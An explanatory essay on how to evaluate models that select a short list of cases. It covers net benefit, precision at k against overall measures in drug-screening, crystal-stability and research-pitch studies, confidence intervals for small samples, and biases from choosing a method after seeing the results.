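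Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model without some threshold. If a model gives a patient a 40 percent risk and nobody knows whether that is high or low, the prediction can't guide a decision. Choosing a list length also implies a view about costs, unless a fixed quota sets the length. An organisation that has room for 200 cases but stops at model B's top 50 is acting as if t were at least 0.37, since otherwise the next 150 cases would be worth pursuing. An organisation that doesn't discuss costs still makes this judgment, but the judgment is harder to criticise.

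The evaluator also doesn't need everyone to agree on a single value of t. If everyone's t lies between 0.05 and 0.20, B's 200 picks are the best of the lists above for all of them. If their values run from 0.20 to 0.50, the best list depends on whose value is used. Vickers and colleagues would then call a model's benefit unproven, or recommend it only to people with particular preferences. That is unsatisfying for an organisation that has to pick one model, but averaging over the range would only hide the conflict between the people who gain from A and those who gain from B.

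Hoessly makes the more serious point that net benefit becomes arbitrary when t is unrelated to the actual harms and benefits of an action. Without a reason for the range, a curve over a conventional one such as 0 to 0.50 is little more relevant to the decision than accuracy is.

Using a model can itself have drawbacks, for example if it requires an invasive test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test with a perfect test to find one positive, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from net benefit. If the answer is 200, the deduction is 0.005, or 5 per 1,000 cases. That wouldn't change the choice between A and B if both need the same test, but it would reduce a net benefit of 0.020 by a quarter.

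### True positives who don't benefit

Another objection is that net benefit counts every true positive as a benefit, whether or not selection helps that person. A patient may have a disease that no treatment can slow, and a student correctly identified as likely to drop out may leave despite extra support.

The usual reply is that t already accounts for how well the action works. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) derives the threshold from the value of each of the four outcomes:

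(1 − t)/t = (value of TP − value of FN) / (value of TN − value of FP)

The numerator is the benefit of treating a positive case. If treatment makes no difference, the numerator is zero and t is 1, so nobody should treat a case unless it is certain to be positive. As treatment becomes more effective, t falls.

Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1 percent of people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10 percent, because a tenth of 10 percent is 1 percent. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 percent.

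This works if the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, but not if the people at highest risk respond least, for instance because their disease is too advanced. No value of t can then correct the list, because the ranking is by how likely the outcome is. The model would have to predict how much each person gains from treatment instead. Vickers and colleagues point out that a version of decision curve analysis exists for such models. It uses randomised trials, since ordinary records show what happened to each person but not what would have happened under the other choice.

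## Do models with better overall scores select better?

Schneider and colleagues proved that general measures aren't aligned with selection, but their proof doesn't show how often these measures are higher for the worse selector. That depends on the measure and on how much the models differ. In the drug-screening study below, balanced accuracy was higher for the worse selector on all five datasets, while AUROC never was. Among 13 models for finding stable crystals, the more accurate of two models usually had better top picks, but there were many exceptions when their accuracies were close.

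### Drug screening

A laboratory may be able to test only a few hundred of the billions of compounds in its computer library against a disease target. It chooses which ones using models trained on earlier test results. The conventional advice was to train such a model on equal numbers of active and inactive compounds and to aim for high balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on actives and on inactives. *One size does not fit all* (Wellnitz, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether following this advice produces good selections.

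They used five public datasets, each with test results for about 270,000 to 350,000 compounds. For each dataset, they trained one model on 80 percent of the compounds. They trained a second on a balanced subset of that 80 percent, containing all the actives and an equal number of randomly chosen inactives. Both models then ranked the remaining 20 percent, where actives were as rare as in the full dataset. They repeated this with ten random splits and counted the actives among each model's top 128 compounds, because one standard test plate has room for 128 compounds at 11 concentrations each.

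| Dataset | Share active | Hits in top 128, balanced training | Hits in top 128, full training | Balanced accuracy, balanced training | Balanced accuracy, full training | AUROC, balanced training | AUROC, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485314 | 1.4% | 57.9 | 90.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 485341 | 0.6% | 5.9 | 12.1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 504466 | 1.3% | 54.7 | 91.1 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
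| 624202 | 1.1% | 19.6 | 40.3 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 651820 | 4.0% | 63.4 | 99.1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The model with full training found 56 to 106 percent more hits than the balanced model across the five datasets (the paper's abstract gives "at least 30%"). Its precision at 128 ranged from 9 to 77 percent, compared with 5 to 50 percent for the balanced model, but its balanced accuracy was 0.19 to 0.29 lower on every dataset. Following the conventional advice to choose the model with the higher balanced accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse selector in all five cases.

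These hits are compounds in the held-out 20 percent that the original experiment had recorded as active, not new laboratory results. The held-out compounds are a random sample of the same collection as the training compounds, so a model would probably find fewer hits in an unfamiliar library.

Most of the conflict comes from the cutoff. For balanced accuracy, Wellnitz and colleagues counted a compound as active if its predicted probability was above 0.5. A model that has learned that about 1 percent of compounds are active rarely predicts a probability that high, so it misses most actives and has low balanced accuracy even if it ranks compounds well. The balanced model, which has high balanced accuracy, flags far more compounds. Its published scores on dataset 504466 imply that it flagged roughly 11,000 of the 62,000 test compounds, about 90 times as many as one plate can hold. Only 6 percent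 of the flagged compounds were active.

AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, was higher for the better selector on four datasets and tied on the fifth. But the differences were at most 0.02, even though one model found up to twice as many hits. AUROC is the share of active-inactive pairs that a model ranks correctly, and the test set of dataset 504466 has about 50 million such pairs, from about 822 actives and 61,259 inactives. Suppose a model has 55 actives in its top 128 and another 36 immediately below. Swapping those 36 with inactives from the top 128 would raise the number of hits to 91, but it would reorder fewer than 5,000 pairs, so AUROC would rise by less than 0.0001.

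The researchers also criticise BEDROC, a variant of AUROC that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. A parameter, α, controls how quickly the weight declines. With α = 20, the worse selector had the higher BEDROC on two of the five datasets. This evidence is doubtful because the published values don't seem to reflect the models' rankings. On dataset 504466 with α = 100, the 55 actives in the balanced model's top 128 should be enough for a BEDROC of about 0.10, but the published value for the whole ranking is 0.08. Applying the formula to the models' yes-or-no predictions, with ties in random order, gives values close to the published ones. If the published values were calculated this way, the comparison has the same cutoff problem as balanced accuracy.

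Even a correct BEDROC would need a suitable α. In a ranking of 62,000 compounds, the first 128 places get only about 4 percent of the weight when α = 20 and about a fifth when α = 100. Precision at 128 has no α to set, which is one reason Wellnitz and colleagues prefer it.

They attribute the balanced model's poor top picks to the unrealistic proportion of actives in its training data, and expect adding artificial actives to do the same harm as removing inactives. This explanation is incomplete, because changing the proportion of actives multiplies every compound's true odds of being active by the same factor, which leaves the best possible ranking unchanged. A more likely cause is that balancing discarded between 96 and 99 percent of the inactives, so the model had much less to learn from. The cause matters for how to train a model, but it doesn't affect the comparison of measures, since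 precision at 128 would still be higher for the better selector either way.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact list length or model type. The main comparison used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and two other common methods gave similar results. For lists of 16 to 1,000 compounds, full training was consistently better on every dataset except 485341, which had the fewest actives.

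### Predicting which crystals are stable

Positives are more common in Matbench Discovery, the benchmark for crystal stability, where about 15 percent of the test crystals are stable. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of known competing materials made of the same elements has lower energy. Researchers can calculate the energy with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, but DFT takes so much computation that it accounts for up to 45 percent of one British supercomputer's use. A machine-learning model can estimate the energy far faster and select which crystals to check with DFT.

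The benchmark uses each estimate to calculate the crystal's distance from the convex hull, the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations of known materials. A crystal counts as stable if that distance is zero or less. The benchmark checks the predictions against DFT, so a success is a crystal that is stable according to DFT, whether or not anyone has made it.

Developers have usually judged such models by their mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and calculated energies. Riebesell and colleagues show that this measure can be badly misleading. A rule that assigns every crystal the average value has a mean absolute error of 0.124 electronvolts (eV) per atom, lower than the 0.138 eV of CGCNN, an early neural network for crystals. But the rule can't rank crystals, because it gives them all the same value. CGCNN can, and 59 percent of the 10,000 crystals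 it ranks as most stable are stable, almost four times the base rate.

Even a model with a small mean error can have many false positives, because so many crystals lie close to the boundary. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrystalJev*, found 1.6 times as many test crystals in the 0.025 eV per atom just above it, where crystals are unstable, as in the same interval below it. Errors therefore move more unstable crystals across the boundary than stable ones. If the density of crystals grows exponentially with distance E, as e to the power κE, and the model's errors are normally distributed, then

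P(stable | predicted distance t) = Φ((b − κs² − t)/s)

Here b is the model's average error, positive if it predicts energies that are too high, and s is the spread of its errors. The ratio of 1.6 implies that κ is about 19 per eV. For a model with b = 0 and s = 0.03 eV, a crystal predicted to lie on the boundary has a 29 percent chance of being stable. The prediction would have to be about 0.055 eV below the boundary for the chance to reach 90 percent.

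Across the 65 real models that Kang and colleagues examined, the formula's predictions for crystals at the boundary correlated at 0.96 with the estimated chances. When models trained on the benchmark's standard data placed crystals within 0.005 eV of the boundary, only 19 to 46 percent of those crystals were stable, depending on the model. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) describes a different test, on metal alloys, in which one model identified 84 percent of the stable structures but had a precision of only 31 percent.

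Someone who checks only the top of the ranking avoids most of these borderline cases. The table compares six of the 13 models in an early version of the benchmark, with errors in eV per atom.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean error, all crystals | Mean error, top 10,000 | Precision, all crystals called stable | Precision, top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2 | 94.1% | 0.036 | 0.031 | 77.1% | 96.7% |
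| MACE | 87.8% | 0.057 | 0.087 | 57.7% | 79.8% |
| CHGNet | 85.1% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 51.4% | 85.1% |
| MEGNet | 82.6% | 0.130 | 0.304 | 45.2% | 46.2% |
| CGCNN | 81.8% | 0.138 | 0.165 | 43.6% | 59.3% |
| M3GNet | 81.3% | 0.075 | 0.101 | 44.1% | 76.7% |

The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 70 of them, the more accurate model also had higher precision in its top 10,000. Mean error was a slightly better guide, since the model with the lower mean error had higher precision in 72 pairs. EquiformerV2 ranked first on accuracy, mean error and precision, so choosing the top model on any of these measures would have given the same result.

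The exceptions can be large, however. MACE is more accurate than CHGNet, but its top 10,000 predictions contain about 530 fewer stable crystals. MEGNet is slightly more accurate than M3GNet, but its top 10,000 contain about 3,050 fewer.

In five of the eight pairs where the more accurate model selects worse, that model is MEGNet. Its mean error is more than twice as large on its top 10,000 crystals as on all crystals, and its precision there is hardly higher than among all the crystals it predicts to be stable. Ranking by predicted energy tends to put the crystals whose energy a model underestimates most at the top, so a few very large underestimates can fill the top of the list without raising the model's average error much. CHGNet's errors are no larger at the top of its list than elsewhere, which helps explain why it selects better than MACE.

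In *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) plot precision and recall as a simulated search works down each model's list of crystals, starting with the one ranked most stable. CHGNet starts with higher precision than EquiformerV2 and several other models that are more precise over their full lists. But by 10,000 crystals, EquiformerV2 is well ahead of CHGNet, so the best overall model is the better choice for a long search but not for a short one.

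Precision can rise again further down the list. For several models that predict energy without simulating how the atoms settle into place, precision drops to 60 percent or less within the first 5,000 crystals, recovers slightly between 5,000 and 30,000, and then falls again. Precision measured at a single value of k would not show this pattern.

### The best models today

Models have improved so much since then that the choice among the best of them matters less. The top ten models on the current leaderboard from Riebesell and colleagues, whose newest entries date from 31 October 2026, have accuracies between 97.2 and 98.0 percent. The first, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, has an accuracy of 98.0 percent, a mean error of 0.017 eV per atom and an acceleration factor of 6.09. A closely related model, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM, has the same mean error and a slightly lower accuracy, 97.9 percent, but a higher acceleration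 factor, 6.16 out of a maximum of about 6.5.

Further down, the rankings differ more from one measure to another. Allegro-OAM-L has a smaller mean error than ORB v2 MPA, 0.022 against 0.028, and slightly higher accuracy. But 92.4 percent of the crystals that ORB predicts to be stable are stable, compared with 86.7 percent for Allegro.

These differences don't prove that the model with the higher factor ranks crystals better. The leaderboard calculates the factor for everything a model calls stable, so a model can raise it by calling fewer crystals stable. An older copy of the leaderboard, Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, lists a true-positive rate of 84.1 percent for ORB and 92.3 percent for Allegro. ORB therefore calls about 30,000 crystals stable and Allegro about 35,000. The two DPA models show the same trade-off. The one with the lower factor finds about 94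 percent of the stable crystals, and the other finds about 92 percent. For a laboratory that can check 10,000 crystals, a fair comparison would use each model's top 10,000.

The two DPA models probably have similar precision on their top 10,000 predictions. Across everything they predict to be stable, their precision is 93 and 94 percent. If precision is at least as high at the top of the ranking as further down, at least 93 percent of each model's top 10,000 would be stable.

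The leaderboard's default order is a worse guide for this purpose than accuracy is. Half of the composite score behind it depends on predicting stability, and the rest on predicting crystal geometry and atomic vibrations. eqV2 M, a larger version of EquiformerV2, ranks only 42nd, although it has an accuracy of 97.5 percent and a precision of 92.4 percent. MACE-MPA-0 ranks 25th, with an accuracy of 95.4 percent and a precision of 85.3 percent. Someone who only needs to find stable crystals would do better with eqV2 M.

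### Training models to rank

It may also help to train a model directly for selection. *A New Perspective on Classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) used 14 business datasets to compare ordinary classifiers with models trained to rank cases. The tasks included detecting fraud, assessing credit and predicting which customers would leave. The share of positive cases ranged from 0.16 to 33 percent across the datasets.

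The researchers assumed that capacity was uncertain, with a median of 100 cases, and gave each place in the ranking a weight equal to the chance that capacity would reach it. The 100th place had a weight of 0.5, and the 1,000th a weight of about 0.01. They trained one ranking model to maximise the weighted number of positives and another to maximise weighted profit. They trained the ordinary classifier to predict probabilities for all cases, with no extra weight on the top-ranked ones. All models used gradient-boosted trees.

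Averaged over the datasets, the ranking model for positives had an expected precision of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary classifier. The ranking model for profit had an expected profit of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary classifier and 0.29 for a classifier that took costs into account. The ordinary classifier had the highest average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, at 0.942, slightly above the 0.937 of the ranking model for positives. Someone choosing by average precision would therefore have picked the model with the lowest expected precision of the four.

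That reversal is uncertain because an average precision above 0.9 is implausibly high for datasets where, on average, only 13 percent of cases are positive. It is especially implausible when precision at the top of the same ranking is about one half. The researchers may have calculated average precision for the more common class, or averaged it over both classes. In either case, it would mostly measure how well the models find negatives.

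Vanderschueren and colleagues call classification "inherently suboptimal" when capacity is limited. For precision, this conflicts with Tasche's proof that ranking by the true probabilities gives the best possible top picks, unless the problem is that the probabilities are estimated imperfectly. A model with limited data or flexibility will make errors somewhere, and training it to rank can move those errors away from the top. That advantage should shrink as the probability estimates improve.

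The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of learning to rank. The classifier that took costs into account had an expected precision of 0.59, also well above the ordinary classifier's 0.50, even though it wasn't trained to rank. The ordinary classifier was at a disadvantage on profit because it ordered cases by probability and ignored how much money each involved. Multiplying the probability by the amount at stake would be a simple remedy, but the comparison of four methods didn't include it.

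### When overall and top-of-list measures diverge

The two measures rank the crystal models similarly, partly because the models' accuracies vary so widely, from 67 to 94 percent. A model that is much more accurate overall usually has better top picks as well. The more accurate model has the worse top picks in six of the 20 pairs whose accuracies are within 4 percentage points of each other, but in only two of the other 58 pairs.

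This helps explain why Schneider and colleagues found so little agreement between general measures and precision at k. Their ten classifiers were probably much closer in quality than the 13 crystal models. Someone choosing a model for a real task is usually also comparing models of similar quality, because the weak ones have already been ruled out.

Kang and colleagues found that models with F1 scores less than 0.01 apart could differ about ninefold in the length of the shortlist that a statistical method certified. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, measured here at the stability boundary. The method certifies the longest shortlist it can while keeping the expected share of false positives at or below 10 percent.

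Disagreement is also more likely when k is a tiny share of all cases. In the drug study, 128 compounds were about 0.2 percent of each test set, so which compounds made the top 128 had little effect on AUROC. The crystal comparison used the top 10,000 of 215,000, or almost 5 percent, so a model was less likely to be good overall but poor at the top.

Rare positives make the problem worse because even a tiny false-positive rate can fill a short list. With 61,259 inactives, as in dataset 504466, a rate of 0.2 percent produces about 123 false positives, almost enough for a whole plate. With 822 inactives and 822 actives, the same rate would produce only one or two. But the measures can disagree even when positives are common, as they often did for the privacy attacks described earlier, where half the test cases were members.

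The top picks aren't always the right cases to select. In materials discovery, a model can make a quick prediction from a crystal's initial structure or first run a slower simulation, called a relaxation, that lets the atoms settle. Kang and colleagues considered a laboratory that can relax only a tenth of its candidates before deciding which to pursue. Relaxing those with the highest probability of being stable achieved at most 4 percent of the benefit of relaxing every candidate, because the laboratory would have pursued them anyway. Relaxing those closest to the point where the decision would change achieved 76 to 78 percent. That kind of selection requires good probabilities near the decision threshold, which precision at k doesn't measure.

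## How much a result from a few confident predictions proves

The drug and crystal studies counted successes in lists of 128 compounds and 10,000 crystals. But some of the most striking figures for confident predictions come from only 12 or 20 cases, usually with models that can leave the other cases unanswered.

### Abstention and coverage

A model abstains when it gives no answer because its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of cases it does answer. To measure how much abstention improves accuracy, an evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence, calculates accuracy on the most confident tenth, quarter, half and so on, and plots accuracy against coverage. In the 100-case example, accuracy is 90 percent at 10 percent coverage, 67 percent at 60 percent coverage, and 62 percent when the model answers every case.

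The model itself doesn't improve as coverage falls, because

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on the rest

At 10 percent coverage, the model in the example leaves 90 cases for someone else to decide. It would have been right on 59 percent of them.

Abstention helps only if a model tends to be more confident when it is right. Its confidence scores don't need to be calibrated if it answers a fixed share of cases, but they do under a rule such as "answer when confidence is above 90 percent", since an overconfident model would answer far too often.

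### Research pitches in eight fields

Gong and colleagues trained models to sort research pitches into four journal tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and they report unusually detailed results on abstention. They had a language model condense social science articles published after June 2025 into pitches of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the journal and the authors' names. In economics, for example, the exceptional tier consists of the field's five most prestigious journals. They tested the models on 120 pitches in management and 200 in each of seven other fields, with each field's pitches divided equally among the four tiers.

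In each field, the researchers trained three language models on between 2,094 and 5,593 other pitches labelled with their tiers. A model's confidence is again the probability it assigns to the tier it predicts. The table's second column gives the best model's accuracy on all pitches, and the other columns give the three models' average accuracy on their most confident predictions.

| Field | Best model, all pitches | Most confident half | Most confident quarter | Most confident tenth |
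|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 75% | 92% | 98% |
| Management | 59.2% | 68% | 77% | 97% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 64% | 67% | 82% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 65% | 77% | 93% |

Averaged over all models and fields, accuracy is 61 percent on all pitches (guessing would give 25 percent) and 94.6 percent on the most confident tenth, so it is about 57 percent on the rest.

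The models were clearly right more often when they were more confident, which was not true of every judge in the study. The researchers also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate management pitches and state their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model not trained on these tiers, was right on 32 percent of pitches across the eight fields, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 63 percentage points.

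Confidence can rank predictions well even when its values are far off. One of the three management models, for example, was right on 11 of its 12 most confident predictions, although its confidence was off by 36 points on average, the worst calibration of any trained model in the study.

Gong and colleagues propose leaving uncertain pitches to human reviewers, but their own data give this only limited support. A majority vote of the experts matched the journal's tier on 42 percent of the 89 management pitches where the vote wasn't tied, while the models were right on about 54 percent of the pitches outside their most confident tenth. Reviewers may still help. Among those 89 pitches, the experts were right on 13 that a combination of two models got wrong, though they were wrong on 32 that the combination got right.

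### What 12 out of 12 proves

The most confident tenth is 20 predictions per model in most fields and only 12 in management. Two of the three management models were right on all 12.

If a model's 12 most confident predictions are all correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74 to 100 percent. A model that was right 74 percent of the time on such predictions would still have about a 2.5 percent chance of getting 12 in a row right, and 2.5 percent is the usual cutoff for one end of the interval. In general, the lower limit after k correct predictions out of k is 0.025 to the power 1/k.

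The table gives exact 95 percent intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution, for several results from the study and for one much larger sample.

| Correct predictions | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 62% to 99.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 98% |

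A model would need 36 correct predictions out of 36 to raise the lower limit to 90 percent, and 72 out of 72 to raise it to 95 percent.

Getting 12 out of 12 right is still good evidence that the confident predictions are better than the rest. If they were right only 58 percent of the time, like the management models' predictions as a whole, the chance of getting all 12 right would be less than 1 in 500. But 12 cases are too few to show whether the error rate is nearer 1 percent or 25 percent, which an editor needs to know before rejecting pitches without review.

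In management, the three models were right on 35 of the 36 predictions in their most confident tenth, but on only 20 of 36 (56 percent) in the next tenth, slightly below their accuracy on all pitches. The high figure for management therefore calls for some caution, because it depends on exactly where the cutoff falls. In economics, the models were right on 59 of 60 predictions in both tenths, so the high figure there doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

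Pooling the fields gives a firmer result. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models trained in every field, was right on 145 of 152 predictions when the most confident tenth of its predictions in each field were combined, which gives an interval of about 91 to 98 percent. This supports the general finding that confident predictions are much more accurate, but a political science journal can't rely on the pooled figure, since the same model was right on only 16 of its 20 most confident predictions in that field. Pooling the three models as well would add less evidence than the same number of independent predictions, because the models judged the same pitches and often gave the same answers.

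The paper also states that every field had at least one high-confidence subset with 100 percent accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the subset can be any size. If three models are each right 80 percent of the time on their single most confident prediction, and their errors are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one has a one-prediction subset with 100 percent accuracy.

### Being sure that a pitch is weak

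An editor looking for the best pitches needs to know how often the models are right when they label a pitch exceptional. Gong and colleagues report precision for each tier over all predictions, but not within the most confident tenth.

In seven of the eight fields, the best model was right more often when it labelled a pitch "limited" than when it labelled one "exceptional". Across all eight fields, 81 percent of "limited" labels were correct (264 of 324), compared with 64 percent of "exceptional" labels (238 of 372). In psychology, the remaining field, about 90 percent of each were correct.

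In economics, the best model was right on 77 of the 82 pitches it placed in the two lower tiers, but on only 23 of the 36 it rated exceptional. Its 20 most confident predictions were all correct, but all 20 could have placed pitches in the lower tiers. If so, they would help an editor reject weak pitches but not identify strong ones.

Some lower-tier labels may also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the quality of the idea. The lowest tier in sociology includes two journals about tourism and hospitality, and in business and finance it includes several accounting journals. A model could learn to put pitches about tourism in the lowest tier without judging their quality. The researchers argue that the models didn't rely on such shortcuts because the same models scored close to chance before training. But at that point the models had seen no examples of how the study sorted journals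 into tiers, so the comparison can't show whether they later learned to recognise topics.

When four management models all agreed on a label for a pitch that really was exceptional, they were right 14 out of 14 times. This figure leaves out any weaker pitches that the models unanimously called exceptional, so it doesn't give the precision of their unanimous "exceptional" labels. The four models also agreed on a wrong label for 15 pitches from the other three tiers. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent (14/29), if all 15 wrong labels were "exceptional", to 100 percent, if none were.

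Answering only when all four models agreed was about as accurate as answering only when a single model was confident. The four agreed on 51 of the 120 management pitches and were right on 71 percent of those. A single model was right on 67 to 70 percent of the 60 pitches it was most confident about.

An editor needs to know precision at k, with pitches ranked by their predicted probability of being exceptional. Even that would be measured on a test set in which a quarter of the pitches are exceptional, a proportion unlikely to match a journal's real submissions.

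### A ranking that works only in its top half

Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, reports a similar contrast on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. A small open language model answered each problem four times, and its most common answer counted as final. The final answer was right on 62 problems.

Kaliaperumal then built a second model, a logistic regression, to estimate how likely each final answer was to be correct. It used seven signals that didn't require knowing the correct answer, including how many of the four answers agreed, how many different answers there were, whether the final answer matched one produced without random sampling, and how long the worked solutions were.

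Of the 50 answers with the highest estimated confidence, 47 were correct. Of the top 75, 53 were correct. Subtracting one group from the next gives the results further down the ranking:

| Position in the confidence ranking | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| 51 to 75 | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| 76 to 100 | 9 of 25 | 36% |

The 25 lowest-ranked answers were right slightly more often than the 25 just above them, although the difference could easily be chance. Below the top half, the ranking shows no sign of separating right answers from wrong ones. Raising coverage from 50 to 75 percent would add 6 right answers and 19 wrong ones, a marginal precision of 24 percent.

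The AUROC of 0.83 does not show this. A score that only separated the top 50 from the bottom 50, with ties within each half, would have an AUROC of 0.84 on the same data, so the ranking within the two halves adds nothing to the AUROC. One plausible explanation is that the second model mainly detects whether the four answers agree, and has little information to use when they don't.

The 94 percent comes from 50 cases, so its interval of 83 to 99 percent is narrower than those for the research pitches. That interval accounts only for chance in which problems were in the test, not for the choices that produced the confidence model.

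Kaliaperumal obtained the two headline figures differently. For the 62 percent, he tried prompts and settings on 16 problems, then ran the best combination once on 100 others that he had set aside. He designed the confidence model, a regression on seven signals, only after seeing which of those 100 answers were correct. He fixed the signals and the coverage levels before scoring the model, and he used cross-validation, so the version that scored each answer had not been trained on it. Cross-validation prevents the regression from memorising individual answers, but he could still have chosen an approach that happens to suit these 100. Kaliaperumal describes the result as exploratory and says it needs confirmation on independent data.

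### Choosing after seeing the results

The same predictions can support very different claims, depending on the confidence cutoff. One of the management models in the pitch study was right on all of its most confident 10 percent of predictions, 89 percent of its top 15 percent and 75 percent of its top 20 percent. Gong and colleagues publish all of these figures, but someone who chose one after seeing them all could describe the model's confident predictions as perfect or as wrong a quarter of the time.

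Choosing between methods has the same effect. Suppose a team tries ten methods, each of which is right with probability 0.8 on each of its 20 most confident predictions. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will get 18.5 of 20 right on average, or 93 percent. There is about an even chance that at least one will get 19 or 20 right. If one does and the team reports only that method, readers will see an accuracy of at least 95 percent from a method whose true rate is 80 percent.

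This can happen even with honest, well-designed methods, because the team picks the method with the best combination of skill and luck, and the luck won't carry over to new cases. Real methods share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller than in this calculation. The headline figure of 94.6 percent for research pitches largely avoids the problem because it averages all 24 combinations of model and field.

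### How much searching can produce by chance

Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tries to measure this effect directly, using a program that processes the biomedical literature and lists 20 topics a year that it predicts will grow quickly. A topic counts as a success if the number of articles about it each year triples within three years and reaches at least 100. Of the 120 places on the program's lists for 2017 to 2022, 85 went to successes, a precision of 71 percent. Random choice among the same candidate topics would give 26.7 successes on average, or 22 percent.

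Gracia had also tried 262 statistical measures and 1,320 pairs of them, so a sceptic could suspect that one would look good by luck. A permutation test estimates how good the luckiest would look:

1. Keep the list that each method produced.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the topics, so that no method has any real skill.
3. Count the successes of every method and record only the highest count.
4. Repeat the shuffle 20,000 times.

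The highest count in any of the 20,000 shuffles was 47 of 120. A search this wide could therefore raise precision from 22 to 39 percent by chance alone, but no shuffle came near 71 percent.

The test covers only the methods in the catalogue. Gracia developed the final program over several months while knowing which topics had succeeded, and its design includes 20 constants and its own rule for selecting candidate topics. Shuffling the outcomes afterwards can't reproduce all the decisions Gracia made in response to the real outcomes.

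In a smaller comparison on an earlier version of the data, the best combination of methods, chosen after seeing the scores, found 88 successes. When Gracia ran the same selection procedure without access to the scores, the combination it chose found 82. Seeing the scores added six successes, or 5 percentage points of precision.

Information about outcomes can also leak into a test by accident. Gracia tested a revised version of the program on past years and later found that the test had used data up to 2025 for every year. For example, the program had judged topics from 2021 using data that included the later decline of COVID-19 research. Without that information, the revision performed far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

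### Fixing the list before the outcome

The most direct remedy is to fix the method, k and the definition of success before anyone can know the results. Gracia always uses 20 places, arguing that a program would prove nothing if its list could be lengthened until it contained a success.

When outcomes are already known, an evaluator can choose the method and cutoff on one part of the data, then measure precision once on another. Kaliaperumal obtained the 62 percent this way. If the evaluator then tries another version on the second part, that part no longer provides an independent test.

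A forecaster can commit to a list of predictions before the outcomes are known. Gracia has done this for six lists by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each, timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The topics stay secret until the predictions are scored, which is due in early 2029 for five of the lists and in early 2030 for the sixth.

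Gracia declared all six sealed lists in advance, along with earlier versions that he withdrew. This matters because someone could otherwise seal many lists and later reveal only the best. Only two of the six use exactly the program that scored 85 of 120. He sealed the first five lists 14 or 15 months after the date of their data. Some of the growth they predict was already visible by then, although the program was not supposed to read later data.

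Each list also has only 20 topics. If ten of them succeed, the 95 percent interval for the success rate will run from 27 to 73 percent. That range is above the 22 percent expected from random choice, but it includes the 71 percent from the past data. One list could therefore show that the program has some skill without showing whether the earlier figure was inflated.

The future verdicts matter more than usual here because Gracia has not published how the program works, so outsiders can't rebuild it. He also has a financial interest in the company that owns the program and sells its lists.

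Fixing the definition of success is just as important as fixing k. Gracia recalculated the results under nine other definitions, chosen beforehand, that varied the growth threshold, minimum size and time horizon. Among the eight that could be applied to all 120 places, the number of successes ranged from 57 to 102. The program beat random choice on past data under all nine definitions, finding 2.5 to 5 times as many successes depending on the definition.

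### Intervals, curves and related cases

Any precision figure based on a small k should come with a confidence interval, but the bootstrap, a common way to calculate one, can fail when k is small. It draws many random samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the precision varies between them. If all 20 predictions were correct, every sample is also 100 percent correct, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The exact binomial interval still shows uncertainty in this case.

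An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow if an evaluator tries several cutoffs and highlights the best one. A simple, cautious correction is to divide the permitted 5 percent error rate by the number of cutoffs. With the seven coverage levels in the pitch study, this reduces the lower limit for 20 correct out of 20 from 83 to 75 percent, and for 12 out of 12 from 74 to 63 percent.

Publishing accuracy at every coverage level also helps, because readers can see whether a result depends on one cutoff. It would have shown immediately that Kaliaperumal's ranking does little more than separate two halves. One change Gracia tested in the program increased successes in the top 20 more than any other he tried, but it pushed other successful topics further down, below 20th place, where they don't count toward the main score. He rejected the change. He also tested lists of 60 and reports that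 the extra 40 places beat random choice by much less than the first 20, but he withholds the counts, so readers can't draw the curve themselves.

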